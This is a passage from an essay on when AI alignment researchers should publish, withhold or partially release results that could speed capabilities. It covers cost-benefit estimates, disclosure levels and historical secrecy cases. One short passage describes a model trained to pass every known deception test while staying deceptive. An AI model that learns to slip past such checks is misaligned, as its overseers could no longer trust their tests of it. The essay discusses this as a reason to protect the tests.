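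Nate Soares would raise it for another reason. In a toy example, he supposes that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split among many people working at once, but the other 100 come in four pieces, each of which takes 25 years no matter how many people work on it. If powerful AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if researchers finish all 900 divisible years in exchange. Christiano replied that Soares had offered no real evidence that alignment research has to happen in sequence while capabilities research does not.

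Christiano also had a reason to lower C. He guessed that if AI looks a year more advanced today, powerful AI might arrive only half a year sooner, because making chips, raising investment and training staff also take time. The world would lose a year now and get half a year back later, when researchers can study more dangerous systems. If later years are twice as valuable, the loss and the gain cancel out. He nonetheless thought that by 2023 faster progress was probably harmful overall, and the closer dangerous AI is, the less time remains to make up any of the loss.

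Even if Christiano's 1% is right, it is an average over the whole field. Suppose that one paper in a hundred causes all the harm, and that all hundred are equally useful for safety. That paper's harm would then equal its benefit at Christiano's low estimate, and be ten times its benefit at his high one. His estimate gives most researchers good reason not to worry, but a particular researcher can't use it to determine whether their own paper is the harmful one.

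### Beating the field's average

A popular rule for single results is to publish if the ratio of safety to capabilities is better than the average for the field. The reasoning treats AI development as a race between two totals. Suppose the world needs K more units of capabilities before somebody builds dangerous AI, and everybody else produces r units of safety for each unit of capabilities. A new result adds k units of capabilities and s units of safety. By the time capabilities reach the danger point, the total amount of safety will be

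r(K − k) + s = rK + (s − rk)

Publishing therefore helps whenever s/k is greater than r. If K is 1,000 and r is 0.1, the world will have 100 units of safety when the danger arrives. A result that adds five units of capabilities and one unit of safety raises this to 100.5, so it passes the test even though it seems to help capabilities much more.

The rule depends on several assumptions, and each can fail:

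- Units of progress have to be interchangeable. If Soares is right, a hundred easy safety papers cannot replace one slow piece of theory.
- The result has to be the author's only one, or typical of their work. An author whose other results are far better than average loses time for those by publishing one that barely passes. The fair comparison is with all future research, including the author's own.
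- The average has to be good enough. If the world needs 200 units of safety and is on course for 100, a result with a ratio of 0.15 passes. But if all future research had that ratio, the world would still reach only 150.
- Luck has to play little part. If the world is heading for failure and only a surprise could save it, any result that speeds up the journey leaves less time for the surprise.

The third problem suggests a stricter test, which is whether a result solves a larger fraction of the remaining safety problem than of the remaining capabilities problem. In the example, a result would need a ratio of at least 0.2 to pass. But nobody can measure either fraction, so a researcher estimating both can easily arrive at the answer they want.

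Any test based on a ratio also favours work that does almost nothing, because a paper that adds a tiny amount of safety and no capabilities has an infinitely good ratio. Christiano would rather have ten units of safety with one of capabilities than one unit of safety with none, so he prefers to subtract the harm from the benefit. Hendrycks agreed that the balance between the two is what matters in the end, but he did not trust researchers to judge it, because competition and the rewards for building stronger models would bias them. He wanted them to aim for as little effect on general capabilities as possible. Subtraction gives a better answer when researchers estimate the benefit and harm honestly, and Hendrycks's worry is a reason to have somebody with no stake in the paper check the estimates.

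### What interpretability researchers recommended

Marius Hobbhahn and Chan applied these questions to interpretability in a 2023 essay. They concluded that no single rule fits the field, and that the decision depends mainly on how easily a result advances alignment compared with how much it could advance capabilities. They recommended showing the riskiest work to a few trusted people and organisations first, and widely publishing work that is unlikely to advance capabilities much.

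Hobbhahn and Chan thought publishing was clearly good unless it helped capabilities more than alignment. Understanding a system generally makes it easier to improve, but when they wrote, most advances in capabilities had come from broad ideas and trial and error rather than detailed study of networks. They knew of very few exceptions, one of which was H3.

They did not find this record very reassuring. Better interpretability tools would probably help both safety and capabilities, so the lack of harm might only mean that the tools were not yet good enough to help anyone. They also expected a small number of publications to have most of the impact. An author who has published five minor papers without harm has learned little about the effects of publishing a major one.

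The details of a discovery also affect whether it needs holding back. Networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, which researchers call superposition. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that a technique for separating the concepts in a trained network would be less likely to advance capabilities than a basic insight into how transformers, the standard design for language models, store concepts. Both would count as solving superposition, so a researcher who considered only the topic would treat them alike.

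Hobbhahn and Chan also asked other researchers, whose opinions differed widely. Richard Ngo thought it was clearly good to publish almost all interpretability work. He suspected that people who objected were following a moral rule against causing harm rather than estimating how much harm publishing would cause.

Stephen Casper doubted that interpretability was the right field to worry about, since RLHF was already changing the world. Many methods that make a network easier to interpret also make it perform worse, and he thought those might be especially important to publish. But he thought researchers should often avoid work that is too risky to publish, and that anyone who does it should have no financial stake in the results.

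Nanda agreed that choosing the research matters more than deciding whether to publish it. He wanted interpretability to become a large field that included people excited about capabilities, and thought a strict rule of doing no harm would make this impossible. He still worried about direct effects, but thought trying to trace indirect ones would mostly paralyse people.

Lucius Bushnaq was more cautious, because he expected the field to succeed. He guessed that researchers would need to understand language models well enough to write by hand, rather than train, a model that performed about as well as GPT-2, a 2019 model. Anyone with that much insight could probably make much stronger models. He wanted researchers to set up confidentiality agreements before they needed them, even if only honour bound them to comply. Soares said that if he had magical powers of coordination, he would create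 a large interpretability community that shared everything internally and nothing with outsiders.

Much of this disagreement comes from different expectations of what the field will achieve. Bushnaq and Nanda both thought interpretability had done little for capabilities so far because it was not yet good at anything. Bushnaq concluded that people should prepare for secrecy, and Nanda that they should get better at interpretability and publish the results. A researcher can agree with Nanda about the field and still ask Bushnaq's question of whether a particular result would be dangerous if it worked as well as they hope.

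### The case for publishing almost nothing

Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, argued in 2024 that almost any idea about AI could be an exfohazard (information that is dangerous if it spreads), and that researchers should share such ideas only privately with people they trust. Many more people work on capabilities than on alignment, and they have more money and equipment, so a public idea reaches more people who will use it to build stronger systems than people who will use it for alignment. Leake also thought that slightly altering a plan for a safe AI usually produces a plan for an unsafe one, so even good alignment ideas are dangerous when careless people use them.

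Leake also suggested that if people who care about alignment tend to reason more carefully, they are more likely to have already worked out the ideas they need. Publishing would then help capabilities researchers more, because they have not worked those ideas out.

She rejected the usual excuses for publishing. She argued that repeating a public idea still draws attention to it, that labeling an idea as dangerous also tells readers it is powerful, and that even a small push in the wrong direction does harm. She admitted that alignment researchers had no good system for sharing work privately, and advised them to keep quiet until they did. In the discussion that followed, she made exceptions for theoretical topics such as decision theory and for research on what goals an AI should have, as opposed to how to give it those goals. She also described a more modest aim of getting people to consider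 the downsides of publishing at all.

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, replied that Leake greatly underestimated how hard it is to improve capabilities. He thought that most AI papers contribute nothing and, like Wentworth, that practitioners ignore ideas without strong evidence or a famous supporter. He also thought there are so many plausible ideas that knowing which are correct is worth more than having another. In his view, alignment researchers learn a lot from understanding how the best capabilities researchers think, but were avoiding the subject for fear of saying something dangerous.

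Gao's job gave him a close view of how ideas compete inside a lab, although his employer also benefits when outsiders publish. But his argument does not depend on his position, because the long list of forgotten optimizers supports it, as does Muon's rapid adoption once its inventors had a contest record to show.

Chan agreed with Gao and added that outsiders tend to overrate the novelty of their ideas. Labs keep much of their work secret, so an outsider cannot easily tell how far ahead they are. Someone too afraid to test an idea may also keep overrating it. Textbooks encourage this mistake by describing the clever ideas that worked and leaving out the many that did not. For example, researchers put a great deal of thought into networks that use Bayesian statistics to track their own uncertainty, and most of it turned out to be of little use. Some successful methods worked for reasons quite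 different from the ones their inventors gave.

He also reversed Leake's claim about who needs help, arguing that alignment researchers depend more on criticism from other people. An engineer with a new training method can run it and check whether the model gets better at predicting text, but nobody has an equally clear test for a theory of how an AI might deceive its makers. Secrecy would therefore hurt alignment researchers more than it would hurt their competitors.

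Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, made a similar point with rough numbers. At least ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, capabilities progress would speed up by less than 10%. If they all stopped publishing and this halved their productivity, safety research would slow by 50%. A reader answered that safety research can help capabilities out of proportion to its size, as RLHF had shown. Greenblatt doubted that example, but accepted that his argument would fail if safety researchers produced advances much more useful to the labs than the labs' own work.

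Gao and Chan have the better case for an ordinary idea, since it has to be correct, new and convincing before a lab can benefit. Their argument is much weaker for a tested method. Chan said that an author who makes a special effort to test a capabilities idea is clearly doing capabilities research. But an interpretability researcher can test one by accident. If they remove uninformative examples to save money on their own experiments, they have also tested a cheaper way to train a network.

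*Anti-Slop Interventions?*, a 2025 post, describes most research as useful for both safety and capabilities. It also mentions a colleague who worried that future AIs will read everything safety researchers publish, so almost any publication could do harm if those AIs are likely to be hostile. The post argues against this view. Like Leake's argument, the colleague's applies to nearly everything, so it doesn't help a researcher pick out the few results that need special care.

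### How soon others will find it

Christiano defended his work on RLHF partly by arguing that others would have developed it anyway. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues against this reasoning. Few people work at the cutting edge, and what seems obvious to one of them may not occur to the others. Conjecture's example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game, knew about it for a few years before it spread more widely and labs began to train models to do it. Small contributions also add up if every researcher excuses their own because somebody else would soon make it.

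Conjecture further argued that a small early advance can have large effects later, because progress builds on itself. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, objected that this does not follow from the exponential growth that Conjecture assumed. If capabilities grow at a rate g, a result that raises them by a fraction f brings every later level forward by

ln(1 + f) / g

Suppose capabilities double every year and a result adds 1%. The formula gives about 0.014 years, so powerful AI arrives about five days sooner, whether it was two years away or twenty. Shah concluded that a researcher need only estimate how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same advance.

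The conclusion fails if the result also changes the growth rate, for instance by bringing in new investors. Conjecture raised this concern when it replied that an extra two billion dollars of investment could keep growing. The concern is serious for a product like ChatGPT but much smaller for a technical paper that only specialists will read.

Byrnes draws the opposite lesson from the possibility that others will find a result. If an idea is correct and important, he reasons, people will have to discover it on the way to building human-level AI. He therefore sees little loss in leaving it unpublished and working on something else until they do, when he can discuss its implications for safety openly.

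Withholding a result keeps it from both AI labs and safety researchers, but only until somebody else publishes it. A shorter delay reduces both the benefit and the harm of withholding, so the length of the delay alone cannot show which is larger. The length matters when publication brings a fixed benefit, such as a job or a useful collaborator, because that benefit stays the same while the effects of withholding shrink.

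Nobody can reliably estimate how long others would take to find the same result. A researcher can count the groups working on the same problem and check whether a new tool or model has just made the result possible. If it has, several groups have probably had the same opportunity. Estimates based on the past may be too long now that AI agents run training experiments. The agents are especially likely to find small improvements that anyone could test automatically.

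The labs may also have the result already. Daniel Tan (2026) suspects that they hold a large stock of alignment research they cannot publish because it is too close to their secret training methods. If so, withholding a similar result keeps it only from other outsiders. This is a guess, and it doesn't justify publishing everything. But it is a reason to doubt that an outside discovery is new to the labs, particularly if it concerns the later stages of training, where they do much of their private work.

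### Whom to ask, and advice to beginners

The best person to ask knows current training methods and has nothing to gain from the paper. An interpretability specialist may know what the result is good for but not whether it would save a lab any money. It can help to ask two people separately, one who knows training and one who knows interpretability, and to get their estimates before sharing one's own. They can often answer from the one-sentence version of the result, without the details needed to reproduce it.

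Beginners usually don't need to do any of this. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, written by a newcomer, tries to apply Christiano's A, B and C to single publications. It proposes that researchers compare how many people would use a paper for alignment and how many for capabilities, how much progress each group would make, and how good or bad that progress would be. It acknowledges that hard numbers are almost impossible to get, and advises researchers to think carefully about who they show their work to.

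Nanda objected that these questions were ridiculously hard and that he struggled to answer them about his own research. Many newcomers worry so much about accidentally doing harm that they give up. Telling them to consult an expert first can make this worse, and Nanda said he would publish fewer posts if he had to clear each one with a senior colleague. A first project without a mentor is unlikely to be good research, let alone a breakthrough in capabilities. Nanda thought beginners should concentrate on learning and finding out whether they enjoy the work.

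A commenter who believed that the alignment field had done major harm by speeding up capabilities agreed with Nanda about beginners. The newcomer replied that "I'm new, so this must be safe" is a dangerous thing to be wrong about, because nobody can take back a publication. Someone answered that almost every comment on the internet is irreversible too, and that the size of the likely harm also matters. The newcomer later added a note withdrawing much of the post and accepting Nanda's criticism. They wrote that they had been too inexperienced to judge which research was dangerous, and that trying to avoid even the slightest help to capabilities had held back their own progress.

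Nanda's advice is based on how unlikely a beginner is to find anything important, so it no longer applies once an experiment gives them reason to think they have. A student who trains the same model for half the usual cost should ask somebody about the result, even if it is their first project. They will usually learn that they compared their method with a badly tuned one.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has built the measurement from the opening example and tested it on a small network. All the numbers below are invented.

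The result lets a developer identify training examples from which the network no longer learns anything. This directly makes training cheaper, so the researcher goes on to the other questions. The result would also help safety work by letting people find the examples that teach a model to deceive. The researcher guesses that another group will publish the same result in six months.

Two colleagues help estimate the remaining numbers. They put the chance that labs would use the method during those six months at 10%, and estimate that it would speed up AI progress by 1% if they did. The expected effect is 6 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.006 months of faster progress. With C at 10, this is as bad as losing 0.06 months of the safety field's work, or 36 person-months in a field of 600 technical researchers.

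The method also has a 30% chance of working for finding harmful examples, which would speed up the field's work by 1%. Over six months, this is worth 600 × 6 × 0.01 × 0.3, or about 11 person-months. Publishing would also bring the researcher useful criticism and a collaborator, worth another 6 person-months no matter how soon somebody else publishes. The total benefit is about 17 person-months, less than half the harm, so the researcher should not publish the paper as it stands.

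Changing any one of these guesses far enough would reverse the decision:

| Guess | Value used | Publish if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Time until another group publishes | 6 months | under about 6 weeks |
| Chance that labs use the method in that time | 10% | under about 5% |
| C, the relative badness of faster capabilities | 10 | under about 5 |
| Speed-up of safety work, if the method works | 1% | over about 3% |
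| Chance that the method works for safety | 30% | over about 83% |
| Fixed benefit of publishing | 6 person-months | over about 25 person-months |

The researcher has most control over the chance that labs use the method. A graph of the money saved would attract engineers, but they might overlook a paper that covers only harmful examples and leaves out the cost experiments. If that brought the chance down to 4%, the harm would fall to about 14 person-months and the researcher could publish. An engineer might still work out the other use, so the researcher should ask a colleague who knows how labs train models what else the shortened version could be used for.

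The numbers are too uncertain for a narrow margin to mean much. Halving the estimated chance that labs use the method nearly reverses the answer, and few people can tell a 5% chance from a 10% one. Counting in person-months also treats all safety work as interchangeable, which Soares would reject. When the result is this close, the researcher can wait a month and try to improve the guess that matters most, here perhaps by testing the method on a larger network. If the saving disappears, holding the result back would protect little.

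## Choosing who sees a result, and when

The researcher in the worked example could shelve the paper, publish a shortened version, or show the full version to a few people. In their 2023 essay, Hobbhahn and Chan ranked four kinds of release by effort and audience: a private document sent to a small circle, a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum (linked websites where alignment researchers discuss their work), a preprint, and a conference paper. The table also includes telling nobody, sharing with a closed group, and promoting a demonstration.

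| Release level | Likely readers | What the author cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The author | Months without criticism, and lost credit if somebody else publishes first |
| Named people | A few colleagues, chosen one by one | They know the idea and will take it to their next job |
| Closed group | All members, including later arrivals | The author no longer knows exactly who has read it |
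| Forum post | Mostly people interested in alignment, plus some AI developers | Copies in web archives and in AI training data |
| Preprint | Academics, lab researchers and software that searches new papers | A permanent record, since servers usually keep old versions of withdrawn papers |
| Conference paper | A larger and more mixed academic audience | The reviewers' endorsement, which makes the result easier to believe |
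| Promoted demonstration | Engineers, investors and journalists | Proof that the idea works, which also draws readers to the author's older papers |

An author can misjudge how much publicity a result will get. Hobbhahn and Chan give the example of Nanda's research on how small networks suddenly learn to generalise, which spread widely among academics after he described it in a popular Twitter thread. They also say that most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a small community working on similar topics. A wider audience mainly brings recruits, citations and a better chance of an academic job, so an author who needs none of these can often stop at a forum post.

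AI systems complicate this because they can read posts that people ignore. One alignment researcher thought this was mostly good, since it could make AIs more useful for alignment research, but worried that some texts would teach them to deceive. Another replied that any AI capable of taking over the world could work out the same ideas itself. That reply doesn't apply to tests for deception, some of which Hobbhahn and Chan want researchers to keep unpublished. Otherwise, a developer could train a model to pass every known test while it remained deceptive in ways that the tests miss.

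James Payor, who commented on their essay, thought researchers overrate the benefits of a large audience. He admired Anthropic's work on the circuits inside language models but thought publishing it had probably done harm, and he gave the Hyena architecture as an example of what such work inspires. Hyena is weak evidence for his view, since its main large-scale use so far has been in models of DNA. Payor preferred workshops where the organisers choose whom to invite. Nanda answered that attracting many good researchers to the problem could be a huge benefit.

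### Wentworth's three levels of privacy

Wentworth's advice depends on how directly a result would improve capabilities. For most theory he thinks the "nobody cares" model is enough.

He recommends "keep it to yourself" for a result that could improve capabilities soon and directly. The researcher should not publish it, and perhaps should not tell anyone, because even among a handful of readers, one might use it to build an impressive demonstration. Ordinary precautions are enough, since a spy agency that read the researcher's online documents would be unlikely to make them public.

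The "active adversary" model applies to a result that a government or other capable group is likely to look for, and that would give it a very large advantage without the usual months of work. Wentworth thinks such cases should be rare, and he gives no advice on defending against spies because he doubts he is good at it.

He also warns against assuming that other alignment researchers are safe to tell. They are about as likely as anyone else to run a dangerous program, but less likely to spread an idea in public, because a leak would ruin their reputation with their colleagues.

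Wentworth expects most secrecy to be temporary, lasting until the author has tested whether the idea matters. The measurement from the opening example fits this approach, since a test on a larger network would show whether the saving is real. But a successful result would also attract the labs, so the researcher should decide before running the test who will see the result.

### Releasing part of a result

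A partial release protects a result only if readers cannot easily work out the missing part. The researcher could report which examples taught a model to deceive and leave out the measurement that found them. Readers would still learn that such a measurement exists and roughly what it does, which may be enough for a well-prepared lab to recreate it. But other safety researchers could not check the finding or use the method on their own models. The shortened paper in the worked example would avoid that problem by including the method.

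Publishing a theorem without code gives readers the whole idea but leaves them to implement it. That can take real effort, as Moonshot's engineers found with Muon even though they had working code. Coding agents now do much of this kind of work, so withholding code probably delays readers less than it did in 2024.

The researcher could also send a private copy to safety staff at a lab, who could reconstruct the full result and test it on models that outsiders cannot examine. But the staff work for the lab, whose use of the result the researcher wants to limit, and they cannot forget what they read. At OpenAI, for example, RLHF moved from safety research into commercial products. Before sending anything, the researcher should ask who else at the lab will see it and whether the staff are free to withhold it from colleagues.

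A delay leaves readers with nothing to reconstruct until the release date, and with everything afterwards. Its value depends on how soon others would find the result. Suppose they are equally likely to find it in any month and would take m months on average. Holding it back for T months then buys an expected delay of

m(1 − e^(−T/m))

If m is 6, a three-month hold adds about 2.4 months of delay, a one-year hold 5.2 months, and a two-year hold 5.9 months. Planning for a second year adds little because somebody else will usually have published before it begins. If nobody has published after a year, though, the guess of six months was probably too short. A fixed review date prompts the researcher to make a new estimate.

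Waiting also puts the researcher's credit at risk. niplav, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a way to protect it. The researcher writes up the result and computes a cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone with the text can recompute but that can't feasibly be used to recover the text. An organisation stores the code. If the result later becomes public, the researcher sends in the text, and a matching code proves they had it first.

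The organisation would also pay researchers for waiting. In one version the payment is

d · t / n + p√d

where d is the danger of the result, t is how long the researcher held it back, n is how many people found it, and p is the chance that somebody else would have discovered it. niplav acknowledges that this would pay people to look for dangerous results. An alternative formula replaces the last term with a penalty of (1 − p)√d, but the penalty is small. For a result with a danger of 100 that nobody else would have found, it comes to 10, and the researcher earns that back after a tenth of a year if t counts years. A researcher can use the hash without the payments by posting the code publicly on the day of the discovery.

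### A closed network of researchers

Soares wants an interpretability community whose members, drawn from many organisations, share findings with each other but not with outsiders, and agree not to use them to advance capabilities. He does not think all interpretability research should be secret now, because he thinks the field is still far from insights that would greatly improve capabilities and that closing it would slow its growth. But he expects that if the field becomes successful enough to help, it will have found serious capabilities improvements along the way, and that it would have to become private before finding them. He also thinks that anyone campaigning for secrecy should start with open capabilities research, because it does more harm.

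The agreement would be difficult to enforce, because a member who joins a lab could use an idea there without anyone outside finding out. The risk also grows as the network adds members. If each member has a 2% chance per year of leaking or misusing a result, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is 18% a year with ten members and 64% with fifty.

When somebody asked Payor how a group could keep work private outside a single organisation, he had no good answer, especially for independent researchers. He suggested a website where authors choose who can read each post, perhaps with a legal agreement not to use the work for capabilities without permission. This would show who had read a result and what they had promised, but not whether they kept the promise.

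A researcher can get some of the benefit of publishing by sharing a result with five or six people who already know each other's work. A group that size can find many mistakes, and it is small enough that the researcher can ask each member before adding someone else.

### Ruthenis's rule

Members of a network will disagree about what is dangerous. Thane Ruthenis, an alignment researcher, proposed that people should not pass on information that the person who told them considers an exfohazard, even if they think the worry is absurd. He reasoned that somebody has the most accurate picture of AI risk, but nobody knows who. If everyone leaks whatever seems harmless to them, the truly dangerous information will leak too. If people expect this, they will stop talking to anyone who disagrees with them.

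The rule does not cover anything the listener already knew or later discovers independently. Otherwise, a stranger could forbid somebody to mention birds by declaring them an exfohazard. Under the rule, telling somebody a secret should still not make them more likely to spread it. Ruthenis admits that this protection is incomplete, because a listener might use the secret directly, or be influenced by it and later believe they had discovered it alone.

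One critic asked why he should keep quiet about Alice's research because Bob, who had no part in it, thought it dangerous. Ruthenis had meant that only Alice's opinion would count, since she was the source. The critic accepted that and added a time limit, under which listeners must keep the secret until they would have learned it anyway. Another reader's example was someone who would have made the discovery a week later and so owes only a week's silence. Listeners benefit from guessing an early date, so the limit works best when the source and listener agree on it beforehand.

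The rule still gives the most worried person a lot of power over everyone they talk to. Someone like Leake, who thinks almost any idea about AI could be dangerous, could oblige a colleague to keep quiet about a whole subject after one conversation. The colleague can avoid this by asking what conditions apply before hearing the idea, and declining to hear it if they are working on something similar.

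### Fission research before and during the war

Physicists tried a voluntary agreement of this kind in 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared a uranium bomb. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that publication might have to stop, and promised to cable if anyone agreed on a plan. The historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that weeks passed without a cable, so Joliot's team published its discovery that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

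On 31 March, Szilard and his friends sent Joliot a detailed proposal. Physicists would submit papers to journals to establish who came first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Leading British and American physicists agreed, but Joliot refused a week later. He disliked secrecy, doubted that everyone would comply, and feared losing credit and funding. An American press release had also given him the false impression that the main finding was already public. The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes the refusal to a letter that one group had sent to a journal before hearing about the plan. Joliot's next paper appeared on 22 April, and Weart credits it with prompting official research programmes in Britain and Germany.

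Secrecy was more successful in 1940, after war had begun in Europe. That spring Herbert Anderson and Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, found that carbon absorbs few neutrons, so graphite might work in a reactor. Fermi thought it absurd to withhold the measurement, but agreed when George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked him to. By the summer the physicist Gregory Breit had persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission. His committee held back the sensitive ones, and he expected to publish them eventually with their original dates.

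Weart thought that publishing the carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war, because German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and abandoned graphite. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) gives a different account. In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured the absorption of German graphite at 9.2 millibarns, where a lower number means fewer lost neutrons. American and German physicists were both using a wrong figure for how carbon scatters neutrons. Correcting it reduces Bothe's result to 7.7, compared with 4.1 for the purified graphite that the Americans made for their first reactor.

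The German graphite contained too much boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, and Germany had no good source of the clean petroleum coke needed to make purer graphite. Its main graphite manufacturer had used American coke until imports stopped in January 1940, about three months before Anderson and Fermi's measurement. German army reviewers knew about the boron by February 1942 but judged that making purer carbon was practically impossible. Park and colleagues conclude that abandoning graphite was a reasonable decision. If they are right, publishing the American measurement might have encouraged German physicists to look harder for pure graphite but would not have supplied any, so withholding it achieved less than Weart supposed.

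Unlike wartime Germany, a frontier lab already has the computing power and engineers to use a new training method, so withholding the method could matter more. But Breit had to persuade only a few editors, and he could cite the war as a reason. An independent researcher has no similar influence over other people who make the same discovery.

Silence can also give a secret away. In June 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague reported in an American journal that uranium sometimes splits by itself. According to the American physicist Herbert York, the complete lack of response helped convince the Soviets that the United States had a secret project. Flerov later wrote to Stalin, urging him to build a bomb and pointing out that papers on fission had vanished from Western journals, although it is not clear that Stalin read the letter. Researchers reveal nothing by staying quiet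 about a project they have never mentioned, but if they announce exciting early results and then delete them, they may attract the readers they hoped to avoid.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ proposed the idea in 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* records that GCHQ kept their work secret until 1997.

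Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976. They did not know about the British work, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. A few years after Cocks, three researchers at MIT independently found his method, now called RSA. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) describes GCHQ's claim that it discovered both RSA and Diffie and Hellman's method first. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted that the two groups had made the invention in parallel.

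GCHQ therefore kept Ellis's idea secret for 27 years, but delayed the public's access to it by about six years at most. It also made little use of the time. Cocks recalls in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that the agency considered using his method and concluded, correctly at the time, that it would cost too much. An organisation can keep a discovery secret for years without gaining much from it, while outsiders who might have found a cheaper use don't know it exists.

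We know about this case because outsiders made the same discovery and GCHQ eventually disclosed its own. Such comparisons leave out secrets that nobody has rediscovered or disclosed, so the famous cases probably make independent discovery seem faster and more certain than it is. But six years would be a very long time for a training method today, when many groups and automated systems are testing similar ideas.

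### What US secrecy orders did to later inventions

Economists can use patent records to study thousands of cases, including forgotten inventions. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, with a penalty of up to two years in prison for disobeying. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used the fact that the government lifted almost all the orders together on 30 November 1945, so an application from 1940 could have been secret for five years but one from 1945 for only months. For applications filed in 1940 and 1941, the orders added about two and a half years to the wait for a patent.

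Gross compared secret patents with others from the same year and technical field. Among inventors without contracts from the government's wartime research office, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. The difference came mainly from citing patents filed three or four years after the original, and then faded. This suggests that secrecy reduced follow-on work for a few years but did not suppress the ideas permanently.

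The orders also seem to have kept the inventions out of public view. Gross tracked 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war. Stems from secret patents were no more common than the others in patents or books before 1945, but their use then jumped.

Contractors for the wartime research office showed no detectable loss of later citations. They could get permission to show secret inventions to trusted suppliers, which lends some support to sharing within a closed network. But they also sold to the government, which may explain the difference. Small firms without such contracts were especially likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. An independent researcher who cannot publish may similarly move to another subject.

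de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied later secrecy orders, on patents filed between 1982 and 2000. Nobody can cite a secret patent, so they looked one step back, at older patents that the secret ones had built on. They matched these with similar patents that had received the same number of citations up to that point, but whose follow-on invention was public. The main comparison had 505 patents in the first group and 1,244 in the second, and covered orders lasting more than three years.

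Older patents that the secret inventions built on received 41% fewer new citations during the secrecy period, and 45% fewer when counted until five years after publication. A statistical model better suited to counts put the two shortfalls at 29% and 33%. Secrecy orders lasting less than a year had no detectable effect, as expected, because patents at that time stayed unpublished for about two years anyway. The drop in citations suggests that other inventors did not quickly fill the gap left by the secret inventions.

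A safety researcher would want a fall of that size in follow-on capabilities research, but not in follow-on safety research. Neither study can separate helpful follow-on work from harmful. The comparison is also loose because patent officials could enforce secrecy by law, chose inventions with military uses, and prevented inventors from selling them as well as describing them. The studies are better evidence that secrecy can slow a line of research than of how much it would slow AI.

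They also show why a review date is useful. Wartime orders had no expiry date. Lifting one early required four agencies to agree, and an official noted a "natural tendency" to leave it in place. Since 1951, each order has lapsed after a year unless an agency renews it. In de Rassenfosse and colleagues' sample, orders most often lasted one year, although the average was about four. A researcher could use the same rule for a result of uncertain risk, releasing it on the review date unless somebody can still give a reason to wait. The rule would be a bad one for a method that has already cut the cost of training a large model, because forgetting the date would release the method permanently.

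### When to revisit the decision

Some events should prompt a review before the agreed date. If the effect disappears on a larger network, the main reason for secrecy is gone. If a new tool makes a previously impractical theory easy to use, the researcher may need to share it with fewer people. If somebody who has read the draft joins a lab, the lab may already have access to the idea, and it makes sense to ask that person how they intend to use it. A new safety use can justify sharing the result with the people who need it, without telling everyone else.

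Another group's independent discovery of a result is usually the strongest reason to publish it, because further silence then withholds mainly the researcher's own safety findings. This applies only if the other group has published the dangerous part too. In late May 1940 Szilard persuaded Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, to delay a paper predicting that a reactor could turn uranium into a new element suitable for a chain reaction. In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of that process. Weart writes that they had not noticed its connection with fission, which Turner's paper would have explained to anyone who read both papers.

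## Publishing in a field that AI labs do not read

A researcher can publish a result in mathematics, neuroscience, economics or philosophy, in that field's own terms. This can make a public result as hard to connect with its use as the Berkeley physicists' paper was. A lab would need time, skill and money to find the paper, understand it and convert it into something that works on its models.

The measurement from the opening case, for example, could be published in a statistics journal as a theorem about how far one observation moves an estimate. An engineer looking for ways to make training cheaper would probably not search for such a theorem.

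An author can raise each part of the cost separately:

| Part of the cost | Choices that raise it |
|---|---|
| Finding | A specialist venue, a title and abstract without AI terms, a language few lab staff read |
| Understanding | The host field's vocabulary and notation, a general proof without examples |
| Converting | No code, no worked application, no test on a real network |

The "nobody cares" model relies on people ignoring results they could use, whereas the work of translating a result from another field also slows down people who are looking for it. But each part of that work protects the result only until someone does it publicly. One person can post a link to the paper on a forum, write a good introduction to the vocabulary, or publish code so that others don't have to do the conversion themselves.

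### Evidence from studies of science

Citation records offer some evidence of how long such barriers last, although a citation shows only that an author mentioned a paper. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, studied delayed recognition in 22 million papers from the natural and social sciences. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year. They then added up how far the real record fell below the line:

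B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here ℓₜ is the height of the line in year t and cₜ is the number of citations that year. A paper that nobody cites until its tenth year, when it gets ten citations, scores 45. One whose citations climb steadily to the same peak scores 0.

The scores formed a continuous range, with no clear line between ordinary papers and "sleeping beauties". Many of the papers with the highest scores became important in a different discipline from the one they were published in. A 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson went largely unnoticed for more than a century. Recognition could be slow even for a famous author, since one of the top cases in physics was a paper that Einstein wrote with two colleagues.

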